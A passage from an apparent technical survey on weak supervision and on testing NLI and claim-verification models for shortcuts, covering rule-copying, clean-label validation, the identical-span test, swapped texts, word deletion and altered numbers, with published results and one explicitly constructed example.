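Stephan, Kougia and Roth (2022), in *SepLL*, keep the information about the rules but try to store it separately from the information about the classes. Their model computes a score for each class and each rule. It then adds each rule's score to the score of the class that the rule votes for, and training compares these sums with the rules that matched the text. If the spam class scores 2 and two spam rules score 1 and −1, the sums are 3 and 1. To classify a new text, the model uses only the class scores.

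The model could fit the matches with the rule scores alone, leaving nothing for the class scores to capture. To discourage this, training penalises large weights in the part of the model that computes the rule scores. It also randomly records false matches for other rules of the same class. The text contains no keywords for these false matches, so the model can fit them most easily through the shared class score.

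SepLL averaged 83.1 across eight datasets from WRENCH, a standard benchmark for weak supervision, compared with 77.7 for RoBERTa trained on majority votes. Much of the difference came from the marriage task, where F1 rose from 18% to 43%. SepLL did slightly worse than RoBERTa on film reviews and AG News. KnowMAN averaged 72.3 here, so its earlier advantage over ordinary training may depend on the set-up.

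The separation was incomplete. Stephan and colleagues used the class scores alone to predict which rules had matched, with an average F1 of 88.5%. Higher accuracy therefore does not prove that a model has discarded the rules. However, on most datasets SepLL was almost as accurate on test examples that no rule matched as on the others, which suggests that it had also learned something beyond the rules.

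### Sensor data from steam traps

Hiding a rule is harder when it uses the same measurements as the model. *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring Using Thermoelectric Energy Harvesting* (Malet, Kong and Aragonés, 2026) describes classifiers trained to monitor steam traps, valves that drain water from steam pipes without letting steam escape. The data cover 6,354 time windows from two series of monitoring devices at a pharmaceutical plant in Barcelona. Rules based on temperature, sound and how the valves opened and closed labelled each window with one of six conditions, such as "normal" or "failed open". The classifiers' inputs were computed from the same kinds of signal.

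The researchers first removed the variables that most obviously revealed the label, including label fields, earlier predictions and values taken directly from the rules. With the remaining 108 variables, the best classifier reached 98.5% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.88. They then removed variables that might stand in for the rules, including temperature differences, ratios and measures of valve activity. With 81 variables left, macro-F1 fell to 0.50.

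The first classifier may have been copying the rules, but the second removal also took away physical information that a correct diagnosis might need. Malet and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate these two explanations. They also warn that a classifier might still reconstruct the rules from the remaining temperature, sound and activity measurements. They could not check this directly because the original thresholds were missing from the available records. Two of the six conditions were also reportedly absent from the test period.

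The test labels also came from the rules, which is a larger problem. All the scores measure agreement with the rules, so a lower score could mean a better diagnosis. The keyword experiments are easier to interpret because their tests used true labels. A set of independently inspected steam traps would allow the same comparison here.

### The hidden role of clean labels

Developers of many weak-supervision methods use a clean validation set to choose the training settings and decide when to stop, without training on its labels directly. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested how much the methods' success depended on this. They ran five methods on eight WRENCH datasets, choosing the settings with clean validation labels, with weak validation labels or at random.

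Every method was more accurate than the weak labels it had trained on when its settings were chosen using clean validation labels. With weak validation labels, the methods barely beat the weak labels, and choosing settings this way was no better than choosing them at random. This fits the theory, since a model that copies the rule scores well on held-out weak labels.

The methods' results usually stopped improving at about 30 clean validation examples per category, but those examples were more useful as training data. Zhu and colleagues compared COSINE, one of the best methods, with ordinary training on only the clean examples that COSINE used for validation. COSINE was better with fewer than five examples per category. With ten, ordinary training was already better on most of the text-classification tasks. It needed the most clean data for finding names in OntoNotes, a collection of annotated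 text, where it took 400 clean sentences to overtake COSINE, which had about 115,000 weakly labelled ones.

A fairer way to use both kinds of data is to train on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones. This helped in most cases, but it also removed most of the differences between methods. Ordinary training on the weak labels, the simplest method, then did about as well as the elaborate ones or better. With 50 clean examples per category, the weak labels added less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets.

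### Clean labels that contradict the rule

Zhu and colleagues then tested which clean examples corrected the model. A clean label is evidence against the rule only if it disagrees with the weak label, so they varied the share of clean examples whose two labels agreed while keeping the number of examples fixed.

Accuracy was highest when around 50% of the clean labels agreed with the rule, and it fell substantially when more than 70% did. Clean sets in which every label contradicted the rule also worked fairly well on most datasets, though not on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type. The contradictions therefore seem to account for much of the benefit, but some agreement helps, perhaps because it shows the model where the rule still applies.

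This is hard to exploit in practice. If a rule is right 90% of the time, about 90% of a random clean sample will agree with it, well above the favourable range. A sample of 50 would contain only about five contradictions, and finding 25 would mean checking about 250 examples. A developer who can guess where the rule fails could find contradictions faster by searching there.

Pretraining also made models less likely to copy the rule. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa that had been pretrained on different amounts of text. The version pretrained on a million words always fitted the weak labels better than the true ones. The standard version, pretrained on far more text, fitted the true labels better early in training, even though it was trained only on weak labels, but later drifted towards the weak ones. This drift explains why the stopping point matters so much and why clean validation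 labels help.

### The reply with harder tasks

Zhang and colleagues, in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results on the older datasets but argued that the datasets were too easy, because most have few categories and some have poorly written rules. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has more categories, less balanced data and tasks that need expert knowledge. One task sorts banking queries into 77 types, and another looks for unfair clauses in online terms of service.

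Their measure is the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on clean labels alone catches up with the best use of weak and clean labels together. It was above 1,000 for the two tasks mentioned earlier, which were the banking queries and a set of product reviews. On the unfair clauses, training on clean labels alone had not caught up even with all 200 available clean labels.

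Better rules also raised the crossover point. The ChemProt task is to classify the relation between a chemical and a protein mentioned in a text. Zhang and colleagues revised the keywords with help from a doctoral student in neuroscience and changed seven rules to account for the distance between the two names. The rules' precision rose from 55% to 63%, although they covered slightly fewer examples. Measured by F1, the crossover point doubled from about 800 clean labels to 1,600. The improvement in accuracy was smaller.

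Rules are also easy to reuse. The team translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English, labelled them with existing English rules, and trained models on the original texts with those labels. Models trained only on clean labels needed more than 1,000 examples to match their performance.

The crossover point leaves out some of the clean labels that weak supervision used. The researchers consulted labelled training examples to write the rules, 250 for the product reviews and 24 for the unfair clauses. Adding 250 would not overturn a result above 1,000, but the omission matters when a developer can get only a few hundred labels.

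The value of weak labels depends on the task, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that training on weak and clean labels together usually gave the strongest results. Neither measured how much the trained models still relied on the rules. Both used models of roughly BERT's size, so the crossover points may differ for current language models.

### The same error rate with different errors

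The value of weak labels also depends on the kind of errors they contain. Experiments from 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family tested this by keeping the error rate fixed and changing which labels were wrong.

In the simplest experiment, the researchers represented each science question as a list of numbers taken from a language model. A simple classifier that used only some of these numbers served as the weak supervisor and labelled 13,000 questions. The student was the same kind of classifier but used all the numbers, so it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. It was barely more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels more often than those labels were right.

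The researchers then replaced these labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the original error rate. The student became much more accurate than the labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, which already contained mistakes, the student was about as accurate as the supervisor's labels before the flips. It filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as Li and Cai's 2026 theory predicts for errors that a linear student can represent.

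The next experiment used full language models and several datasets. Depending on the version, the wrong labels were on the longest questions, the shortest, a random selection, or those where a strong model was least certain. The error rate was always the same, but the students' accuracy varied widely. Students learned the errors tied to length very quickly, while with random errors their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

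The researchers also tried the reverse of deleting seed words by adding a sentence to each question that stated the weak label. They measured how much the student closed the accuracy gap between its supervisor and a student trained on true labels. Students closed about 20% of the gap on average without the added sentence and 0.2% with it. A training method that strengthens a student's own confident predictions closed nearly 80% on the original questions, but only about 5% when the questions stated the weak label.

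## The identical-span test: the same text as claim and evidence

The training experiments require the training data and the means to retrain the model. Often a tester has only the finished model and no record of how its developers built the data. A mutation test only requires running the model. In the identical-span test, the tester gives the model the same text as claim and evidence. The correct answer usually follows from the definition of the task, so nobody has to label the pair.

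### Mutation testing and metamorphic testing

In software engineering, mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. It dates from the 1970s, according to Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024), in *MILE*. An engineer makes many copies of a working program and plants a small fault in each, for example by changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". Each faulty copy is a mutant. The engineer runs the tests on every mutant, and if at least one test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant. The mutation score is

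killed mutants / all mutants.

A low score means the tests would probably miss real faults of the same kind. Wei and colleagues apply the method to language models that learn a task from examples in their prompt. The mutants are damaged prompts, such as one with a wrong label or a cut-off example, and the score measures how well a test set detects the damage.

Engineers use metamorphic testing to evaluate the program itself when they have no reliable source of correct answers, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing* that the problem is especially serious for machine learning systems, because people build them to answer questions that nobody has answered yet. Instead of correct answers, the tester relies on a metamorphic relation, which specifies how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes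 in a known way. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) give as a typical relation that paraphrasing a text should leave its label unchanged. The tester can check this without knowing the correct label.

Relations can also involve rankings. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) ranks NLI examples by how strongly the model's internal representation marks one inserted word as a broader category than another, and again by the model's entailment score for the whole sentence pair. The two rankings should agree, but for a RoBERTa model they did not.

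Despite their name, mutation tests on models are closer to metamorphic testing, because the tester changes the input to judge the model. Most metamorphic relations connect two outputs, so a violation shows that at least one is wrong without showing which. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, write such relations as logical rules of the form "if the model gives these answers, it must also give this one". The identical-span test corresponds to their rule that every sentence entails itself. This rule has no "if" part, so a single output is enough to check it, and any violation is an error.

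### Running the test

1. Choose spans that could be claims in the model's task, usually complete statements, from many different documents.
2. Copy each span unchanged into both the claim field and the evidence field, using the same input format as in training.
3. Write down the expected label before running the model.
4. Run the model on every pair and record its answer.
5. Report the share of wrong answers with a confidence interval, and count each kind of wrong answer separately.

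The choice of spans affects which shortcuts the test can reveal. A single copied sentence is often much shorter than the evidence in the training data. A model that has learned to label short evidence NEI, as Qiu and colleagues' placeholder-trained models seemed to, might fail the test because of length alone. To check this, the tester can use the span's original paragraph as the evidence, since it still contains the claim word for word but has a normal length.

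Wording can also cause failures. A model that has learned FEVER's link between negation and refuted claims may label a sentence containing "did not" as refuted even when the evidence is the same sentence. If the model fails mainly on negated sentences and passes on the rest, the wording is a more likely cause than the overlap. False statements can help reveal reliance on prior knowledge. When "Statins increase blood cholesterol" is both claim and evidence, the correct answer is "supported", and a model that answers "refuted" may be using information about statins from its training.

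The confidence interval matters most when there are few failures. If a model makes no errors on *n* independent pairs, the upper end of the exact 95% interval for its failure rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

A perfect result on 200 pairs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.8%, or about one sentence in 55. With 2,000 pairs, the limit falls to 0.18%. Sentences from the same document often share a topic and style, so their results are not fully independent. Taking one span per document avoids this problem.

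### The expected label depends on the task

Any statement entails itself, so an NLI model given the same text as premise and hypothesis should answer "entailment", and a claim-verification model should answer "supported". *Peerispect* (2026), which describes a system for checking claims in peer reviews against the manuscript, uses similar reasoning for one of its benchmarks. The benchmark's claims come directly from the manuscript, so all are labelled "Supported". This makes it easy to check whether the system finds the right paragraph and accepts it as support. But a model that always answered "supported" would also score 100% on this benchmark and pass the identical-span test.

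Finding evidence is a different task, because repeating a claim does not support it. Someone who wants evidence that the Harrow bridge carried 4,000 vehicles a day is looking for something like a traffic count or a second source. A model that finds evidence for claims should therefore reject the identical pair. This matters in practice because, if the collection it searches includes the document the claim came from, the closest match will usually be the claim itself.

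A dataset's annotation rules may allow a sentence to be evidence for its own claim. This is true of *IAM* (Cheng, Bing and colleagues, 2022), for which annotators marked claims about debating topics in Wikipedia articles, along with the evidence for each claim. One sentence states that automation would not result in layoffs, and it counts as both claim and evidence because it attributes this to Harvard Business Review. Another states that AI will never match human creativity, and it has no evidence. For a model trained on this dataset, the correct answer to an identical pair depends on whether the sentence also gives a source or a reason. The tester would have to label each span by hand, which removes the test's main advantage.

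Machine labelling can even put identical pairs into the training data. A prompt in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) instructs a language model to extract criticisms from peer reviews, each with the text that substantiates it. When a criticism needs no support, such as a suggestion for improving the paper, the model has to repeat the criticism as its own substantiation. If a developer turned the output into claim–evidence pairs, a model trained on them could learn to accept restatements as evidence. A tester who has the training data should search it for identical pairs first.

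### The test on the bridge dataset

No one appears to have published results of the identical-span test on a model trained on rule-built claim–evidence pairs, so the results in this subsection are a constructed example. It uses the invented bridge dataset, in which every near-copy is refuted.

In claim verification, the expected label for a sentence paired with itself is "supported". The tester copies "The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and carried 4,000 vehicles a day" into both the claim and evidence fields. The overlap is 100%, so the word-counting model labels the pair "refuted". It makes the same mistake with "Barley prices fell again in the northern markets" and every other sentence.

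On 200 spans, its failure rate would be 100% (95% interval 98.2% to 100%), while the model that compares claim and evidence would make no errors. The identical-span test therefore distinguishes two models that the ordinary test could not tell apart.

A real network may combine overlap with other cues and fail on only some of the spans. The type of error then hints at the cause. Many "refuted" answers would suggest that the model learned from near-copies with altered facts, while many NEI answers would suggest that it was influenced by the length of the evidence or understood the task differently.

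### Published results

Minervini and Riedel ran the largest test of this kind. They trained three NLI models on SNLI and paired each of 1,098,734 training-set sentences with itself.

| Model | Accuracy on the SNLI test set | Sentences that did not entail themselves | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 81.0% | 261,064 | 23.76% |
| DAM | 86.3% | 956 | 0.09% |
| ESIM | 87.3% | 10,985 | 1.00% |

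The number of sentences is exactly twice the number of labelled training pairs, so it seems to count each photo caption once for every hypothesis written about it. The number of distinct sentences is therefore smaller, but still far too large for the differences to be due to chance.

The models' designs may explain their different failure rates. The cBiLSTM reads the two sentences in turn and has no step that matches their words, so it may lose details of the first sentence. DAM and ESIM match each word in one sentence with similar words in the other, which is easy when the sentences are identical. Their low failure rates may therefore reflect good word matching more than an understanding of the sentences. Ordinary accuracy predicted these failures poorly, since ESIM was slightly more accurate than DAM but failed about 11 times as often.

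Minervini and Riedel then trained the models further with a penalty for breaking logical rules. Violations became much rarer, but accuracy on the SNLI test set rose by no more than 0.3 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the improvement.

Language models rarely fail the test. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of identical sentences from mathematical texts. One model got one of 180 pairs wrong, and a larger run produced three errors in 2,312 pairs, or 0.13% (95% interval 0.03% to 0.38%). The first error was on the sentence "We do not include any guiding examples." The model correctly described the two statements as identical, but concluded that there was no inference between them and answered "neutral".

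This explanation resembles the view that a restatement is not evidence. The prompt named the three possible relations but did not define entailment, so the model may have assumed that a conclusion has to add something. The program that extracted the models' answers could also record unclear replies as neutral. The explanation rules out this cause for the first error but not for the other three.

### Near-copies and other blind spots

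A model that has learned "high overlap means supported" passes the identical-span test. This shortcut is at least as plausible as the one in the bridge dataset. In SNLI, for example, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis much more often when the label is entailment than when it is neutral or contradiction. The tester should therefore also use near-copies with one fact changed, because a model with this shortcut will label them supported.

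In another useful kind of pair, the tester changes a word without changing the meaning, so the overlap is the same as in the near-copy but the correct label is different. In the table, the evidence is always "The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and carried 4,000 vehicles a day."

| What the model learned | Claim is identical (100% overlap) | Claim has "each day" for "a day" (92%) | Claim has 9,000 for 4,000 (92%) |
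|---|---|---|---|
| To compare meanings | Supported | Supported | Refuted |
| Very high overlap means refuted | Refuted (wrong) | Refuted (wrong) | Refuted |
| High overlap means supported | Supported | Supported | Supported (wrong) |
| Only an exact match is supported | Supported | Refuted (wrong) | Refuted |

This is mutation testing on a small scale, with the three shortcut models as mutants. The identical pair alone kills one of the three. Adding the near-copy raises the mutation score to two-thirds, and adding the reworded claim raises it to 100%. The near-copy and the reworded claim would kill all three without the identical pair, but the identical pair is still useful because nobody has to check whether an edit changed the meaning.

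Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, tested DAM, ESIM and a conditional encoder, which is similar in design to the cBiLSTM, on near-copies. They put the same sentence in both fields and replaced one word in one copy with its opposite, as in "A soccer game occurring at sunset" and "A soccer game occurring at sunrise". The correct label was always contradiction. DAM was right on 95.8% of the pairs and ESIM on 95.3%, so neither model simply treated high overlap as entailment. The conditional encoder was right on only 50.8%. If it had learned that high overlap means contradiction, it should have done well here. Together with the cBiLSTM's failures on identical sentences, this suggests that such models have more general difficulty comparing two sentences.

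The good results partly depended on familiar word pairs. Most training examples with "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis were contradictions, so a model could label such examples from those two words alone. For opposites that did not appear mainly in contradictions during training, accuracy fell to 50% for DAM and 40% for ESIM, though these figures probably come from few examples. Near-copies should therefore include changes that the model is unlikely to have seen, such as new numbers and names.

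Near-copies were also harder when the changed word was a broader or narrower term. "A girl is on a footbridge" entails "a girl is on a bridge", but not the reverse, so the correct label depends on which sentence is the premise. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues found that ESIM was right on 77.1% of such pairs with the words in their original positions and 57.6% with the words exchanged. DAM scored 84.9% and 78.8%. Separately trained models of the same two designs had almost never failed on identical sentences.

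A recent fact-checker shows a pattern close to the exact-match shortcut. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, trained a ModernBERT language model to find errors in one-sentence summaries of scientific statements. Language models had written the summaries and supplied nearly all the labels. The trained model detected changed units and magnitudes with F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.90, and accepted 96.7% of correct summaries. But when Zhang converted quantities in those correct summaries to equivalent units, such as 95 °C to 368.15 K, the model accepted only 36.5%. It did much better on synonyms, spelled-out unit names and scientific notation, though these tests had only 22 to 30 pairs each. The model seems to have learned to treat a different number as an error without checking whether the two quantities are equal.

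Full overlap does not guarantee support either. Suppose the evidence is "The company that built the Harrow bridge opened in 1931" and the claim is "The Harrow bridge opened in 1931." Every word of the claim occurs in the evidence, in the same order, but 1931 is the year the company opened. *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (2018) proposes a test set of such pairs. It suggests that untrained annotators are very unlikely to write them, which would leave them out of both the training data and the ordinary test data. A tester can add these pairs to the near-copies to catch models that accept any claim whose words all appear in the evidence.

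*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) describes an automatic way to make harder mismatches. It pairs each claim with another claim's evidence, choosing the evidence that shares the most words with the first claim. This evidence may be on a related topic, so a few of the pairs could still need checking by hand.

### When the input is unfamiliar

A model may fail on identical pairs without having learned a shortcut, because it may behave unpredictably on any input unlike its training data. Few training sets contain identical pairs. In the bridge dataset, for instance, no pair has an overlap of 100%.

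The SNLI results show that unfamiliar input does not always cause failure. All three models trained on the same data, and their failure rates ranged from 0.09% to 23.76%. But high overlap is associated with entailment in SNLI, so a shortcut based on overlap would have helped the models answer correctly. In rule-built data where near-copies are refuted, the same shortcut would lead to wrong answers, so the SNLI results cannot settle the question for such data.

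A better control varies the overlap gradually while keeping the correct label the same. In the table, the claim is always "The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and carried 4,000 vehicles a day", and every piece of evidence supports it.

| Evidence | Overlap | Word-counting model | Model confused only by exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The county engineer's report for 1931 records the opening of the Harrow bridge, with daily traffic of 4,000 vehicles. | 50% | Supported | Supported |
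| The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and had 4,000 vehicles crossing it daily. | 75% | Supported | Supported |
| The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and carried 4,000 vehicles each day. | 92% | Refuted (wrong) | Supported |
| The Harrow bridge opened in 1931 and carried 4,000 vehicles a day. | 100% | Refuted (wrong) | Refuted (wrong) |

The two models give the same answer when the claim and evidence are identical, but different answers when the overlap is 92%. Overlap that high is common in the training data, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the word-counting model's error there.

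Reworded pairs need a baseline, because NLI models sometimes change their answers after rewording that preserves the meaning. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, measured how often this happens. They started with examples that an NLI model had labelled correctly and had a language model write five paraphrases of each hypothesis. They kept a paraphrase only if the NLI model itself predicted that it and the original entailed each other. Two annotators checked 100 paraphrases and accepted 99% of them.

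At least one of the five paraphrases changed the model's answer for 12.9% of examples from the dataset it had trained on and 23.7% from other datasets. On the training dataset, a single paraphrase therefore changed the answer for between 2.6% and 12.9% of examples on average. A failure rate of a few per cent on reworded pairs could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. An overlap shortcut should instead produce more errors as the overlap increases, most of them with the same wrong label.

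Automatic checks on the edited texts can only partly replace human ones. Chen and Besenk use an NLI model to score whether the original and edited texts entail each other, and reject an edit if the lower score is below a threshold. They also reject edits that make the text much less probable according to a language model, since a model may fail on clumsy text only because it is clumsy. In one example, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The entailment score is still 0.65, although many readers would say that the opinion has changed. If the NLI model has an overlap shortcut too, many edits like this could pass the check. The fluency check doesn't help with identical pairs, because each text is normal and only the combination is unusual.

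If retraining is possible, the developer can add some identical pairs to the training data with the label "supported" and repeat the graded test. If the model then also accepts the reworded evidence at 92%, it probably failed before because the input was unfamiliar. If it accepts only exact copies, it has learned an exception and kept the shortcut.

Zhang tried a similar remedy by adding correct summaries with converted units to the training data. The model's accuracy on such summaries rose from 36.5% to 98.2%. The same conversion rules produced the training and test examples, so this result alone does not show that the model learned to compare quantities in general. But the model's macro-F1 on SciFact-Open, a separate set of scientific claims, also rose from 0.791 to 0.828, which suggests that the benefit went beyond the conversions in the training data.

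## Other mutations of the claim, the evidence or the pair

A model that always answers "supported" passes the identical-span test, so testers also need edits that lead to other correct answers. The main ones are:

| Edit | Expected response | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two texts | Contradictions stay contradictions, while entailment usually disappears | Words in one text that are typical of a label |
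| Remove a class of words, such as nouns | Accuracy falls towards guessing | Cues that remain when the sentences stop making sense |
| Delete evidence that the claim depends on | NEI | The claim's wording, the topic or prior knowledge |
| Change one fact in the claim or the evidence | The label flips | Cues in the claim, or high overlap |
| Shuffle the evidence between examples | Nearly always NEI | Ignoring the evidence |

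Most of the early work dates from 2018 to 2022 and used models that are small by current standards. Its scores are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use its edits.

### Swapping the two texts

If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, but entailment usually holds in only one direction. *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* (Wang, Sun and Xing, 2018) used this difference to test six NLI models. The researchers swapped premise and hypothesis in the test pairs and scored the models' answers against the original labels. A model that compares meanings should do about as well as before on contradictions and much worse on entailment pairs, where the original label is usually no longer correct.

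The swap moves cues such as "animal" and "outdoors", which crowd workers left in SNLI's hypotheses, into the premise. The table shows how often four of the models gave the original label after the swap.

| Model | Contradiction, original order | Contradiction, swapped | Entailment, original order | Entailment, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 85.9% | 68.2% | 88.0% | 8.7% |
| ESIM | 86.1% | 70.1% | 88.4% | 32.4% |
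| KIM (ESIM plus a database of word relations) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 89.5% | 9.5% |
| ADV (trained by Minervini and Riedel's method to obey logical rules) | 75.1% | 64.6% | 85.4% | 86.0% |

Accuracy on contradictions fell by 5 to 18 percentage points for all six models, so word cues had probably helped them, but it stayed well above chance. The strangest result is that ADV answered "entailment" just as often after the swap. It seems to treat entailment as symmetric, as a model that relied on shared words might. The identical-span test cannot detect this, because swapping an identical pair changes nothing.

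Swap results are harder to interpret for neutral pairs than for contradictions. "I bought books" leaves open whether "I bought 5 books" is true, but swapping the two sentences changes the correct label from neutral to entailment. Wang and colleagues assume that such cases are uncommon because accuracy fell by similar amounts on neutral pairs and contradictions. But this uses the models being tested to validate the test, and for five of the six models one drop was about twice the other. The results for contradictions are therefore more reliable.

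The swap is less useful for claim verification, where it often puts a long passage in the claim field. It would also miss the shortcut in the bridge dataset. The refuted pair has an overlap of 92% in either order, so the word-counting model would correctly answer "refuted" both times.

### Removing words

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted classes of words, such as nouns, from both the premise and the hypothesis. If the sentences no longer make sense, accuracy should fall towards the one-third expected from guessing. BERT scored 83.7% on MultiNLI and still scored 69.8% when the test pairs had no nouns. With only nouns and verbs left, it scored 52.9%. In one pair without nouns, BERT correctly answered "contradiction" for the premise "The intends that with appropriate in developing this" and the hypothesis "The discourages to consult with any".

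Removing nouns lowered accuracy more on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool a model. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first of ANLI's three parts. Talman and colleagues conclude that ANLI contains fewer artifacts than MultiNLI, although the comparison also involves different models and much longer premises.

High accuracy on damaged text does not prove that a model uses artifacts, because some of the meaning can survive. BERT also correctly labelled the pair "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a" as a contradiction. A person might give the same answer, since "not all" conflicts with "every".

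### Deleting needed evidence

*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* describes a more careful kind of deletion, which removes a whole sentence or an optional part of one so that the remaining text stays grammatical. One FEVER claim states that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of a film. If the tester deletes "heavily" from the evidence, the evidence no longer fully supports the claim, and the correct answer becomes NEI. A model that still answers "supported" must be relying on something else, such as the claim's wording or knowledge from pretraining.

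The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on three datasets and edited only examples that all three models had labelled correctly. From the edited examples, they selected 1,000 where all three models treated the remaining evidence as sufficient, 1,000 where all three answered NEI, and 1,000 where the models disagreed. Annotators judged whether the remaining evidence in these 3,000 examples was sufficient.

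When all three models treated the remaining evidence as sufficient, the annotators found it insufficient in 430 cases (43%), so the models had missed the gap. When all three answered NEI (not enough information), the annotators agreed in 972 cases. The models detected missing dates most often (63%) and missing adverbs least often (21%). The researchers chose examples by the models' answers, so the 43% is not an estimate of how often models miss deletions in general.

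*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* also shows why people need to check this edit. In 775 of the 3,000 cases, the remaining evidence was still sufficient. For example, removing "four" from "sentenced to four years in federal prison" still leaves enough evidence for a claim that the man received a federal prison sentence.

### Changing one fact

FEVER claims alone let a model reach 61.7% accuracy, so Schuster and colleagues built a balanced test set in which the claim alone is useless. They started with a claim and its evidence, then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that express a contrary fact. Combining them gives four pairs. One set is about a man named Stanley Williams:

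| | Evidence: he belonged to a gang with roots in Los Angeles | Evidence: he was born in Havana and never left the country |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: he stayed in Cuba his whole life** | Refuted (the original pair) | Supported |
| **Claim: he moved from Cuba to California at 15** | Supported | Refuted |

In the balanced set, every claim appears once with each label, and so does every piece of evidence, so a model that uses only the claim or only the evidence can do no better than 50%. BERT scored 86.2% on FEVER's supported and refuted pairs but 58.3% on the balanced set, where two older models did about as badly.

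The drop probably has other causes besides cues in the claims. Many of the new facts are untrue, so a model that relies on what it learned in pretraining will also give wrong answers. Some labels are also debatable. For example, membership of a Los Angeles gang does not clearly establish that Williams moved there at 15. But two people who relabelled 285 of the 956 pairs agreed with the set's labels 94% of the time.

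The same researchers trained BERT with extra weight on claims that break the usual link between phrases and labels. With these weights, the share of "did not" claims labelled refuted fell from 83% to 35%. BERT's score on the balanced set rose only to 61.6%, which suggests that individual phrases explain just part of the problem.

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) changed the evidence instead, using real edits to Wikipedia. For example, one version of a sentence gives the population of Beaverton, Oregon, as 86,205, and a later version gives 91,757. The first version refutes the claim that more than 90,000 people live there, and the second supports it. The annotators avoided copying exact numbers into claims where possible, because supported claims would otherwise have shared more words with their evidence than refuted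 claims did.

The resulting dataset, VitaminC, contains more than 400,000 pairs, including some with invented revisions of the evidence for FEVER claims. An ALBERT model trained on FEVER changed its answer for only 56% of these claims after the revisions. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%.

The FEVER-trained ALBERT also scored 81% on the balanced set, and a larger version scored 87%. These evaluations may differ in detail from the 2019 one, but training on FEVER does not seem to make a score as low as BERT's inevitable.

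Ordinary accuracy poorly predicts how a model will respond to such changes. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) keeps a FEVER claim fixed and swaps its evidence. One classifier with access to the claim reached about 84% accuracy but tended to keep its original answer after the swap. Another, trained from scratch, reached 99.0% accuracy and changed its answer correctly in 97.2% of cases.

### Newer tests of language models

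Recent work uses more varied edits and larger models. *AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) tests models that check whether a statement is grounded in a source. GPT-4o turns a claim into a graph of its meaning, edits the graph and converts it back into a sentence. The researchers then corrected 200 of these claims by hand to make a test set.

GPT-4o, used as the checker, was right on 90% of claims with an added topic and 90% of claims with added hedging that left the label unchanged. When the hedging was supposed to reverse the label, it was right on only 50%, no better than guessing between two labels. Each figure comes from 20 claims, and some of the intended labels are questionable. For example, one edit turns a claim about a screenwriter's birth date and profession into a claim that the general public doubts them. Evidence about the screenwriter doesn't show whether the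 public doubts these facts, so the right label would be NEI, which the test doesn't include.

#### Altered numbers

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026) changes the numbers in real claims while keeping the evidence fixed. For example, an unemployment rate of "3.5%" becomes "six percent". After training on ordinary claims, Qwen3-8B was right on 95.8% of unedited true claims. When an edit made these claims false, it was right only 6% to 13% of the time, depending on the type of edit. Before this training, it had averaged 63% on the same false claims.

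Ordinary training had therefore made the problem much worse, just as placeholder training had weakened Qwen's ability to recognise insufficient evidence. Aarnes and Setty attribute this to training data that contained no plausible claims whose numbers conflicted with the evidence, so the model learned to confirm claims by their surface form. Its average on the edited claims rose to 97.7% after it was trained on a mixture of original and edited claims.

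A model could reach such a score by recognising edited text instead of comparing quantities. To check this, the researchers grouped the edits by size. Training on edited examples improved accuracy by about 8 points when the edit changed the number by less than 25%, and by 3 points when it more than doubled the number or changed it by a similar amount. They argue that a model relying on signs of editing would gain at least as much on the larger, more conspicuous changes. This is reasonable evidence, although the model may have had less room to improve on those changes.

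A test on VitaminC revealed a different weakness in the model trained on edited claims. When only a number in the evidence changed, the model got both versions of the pair right 54% of the time, against 84% for the untrained model. For instance, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were close, which was enough for the edited claims but not for claims about limits. A tester who edits only the claims could miss this weakness. Training on both kinds of edit raised the share of these pairs it got right to 97%.

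#### Claims with a less obvious error

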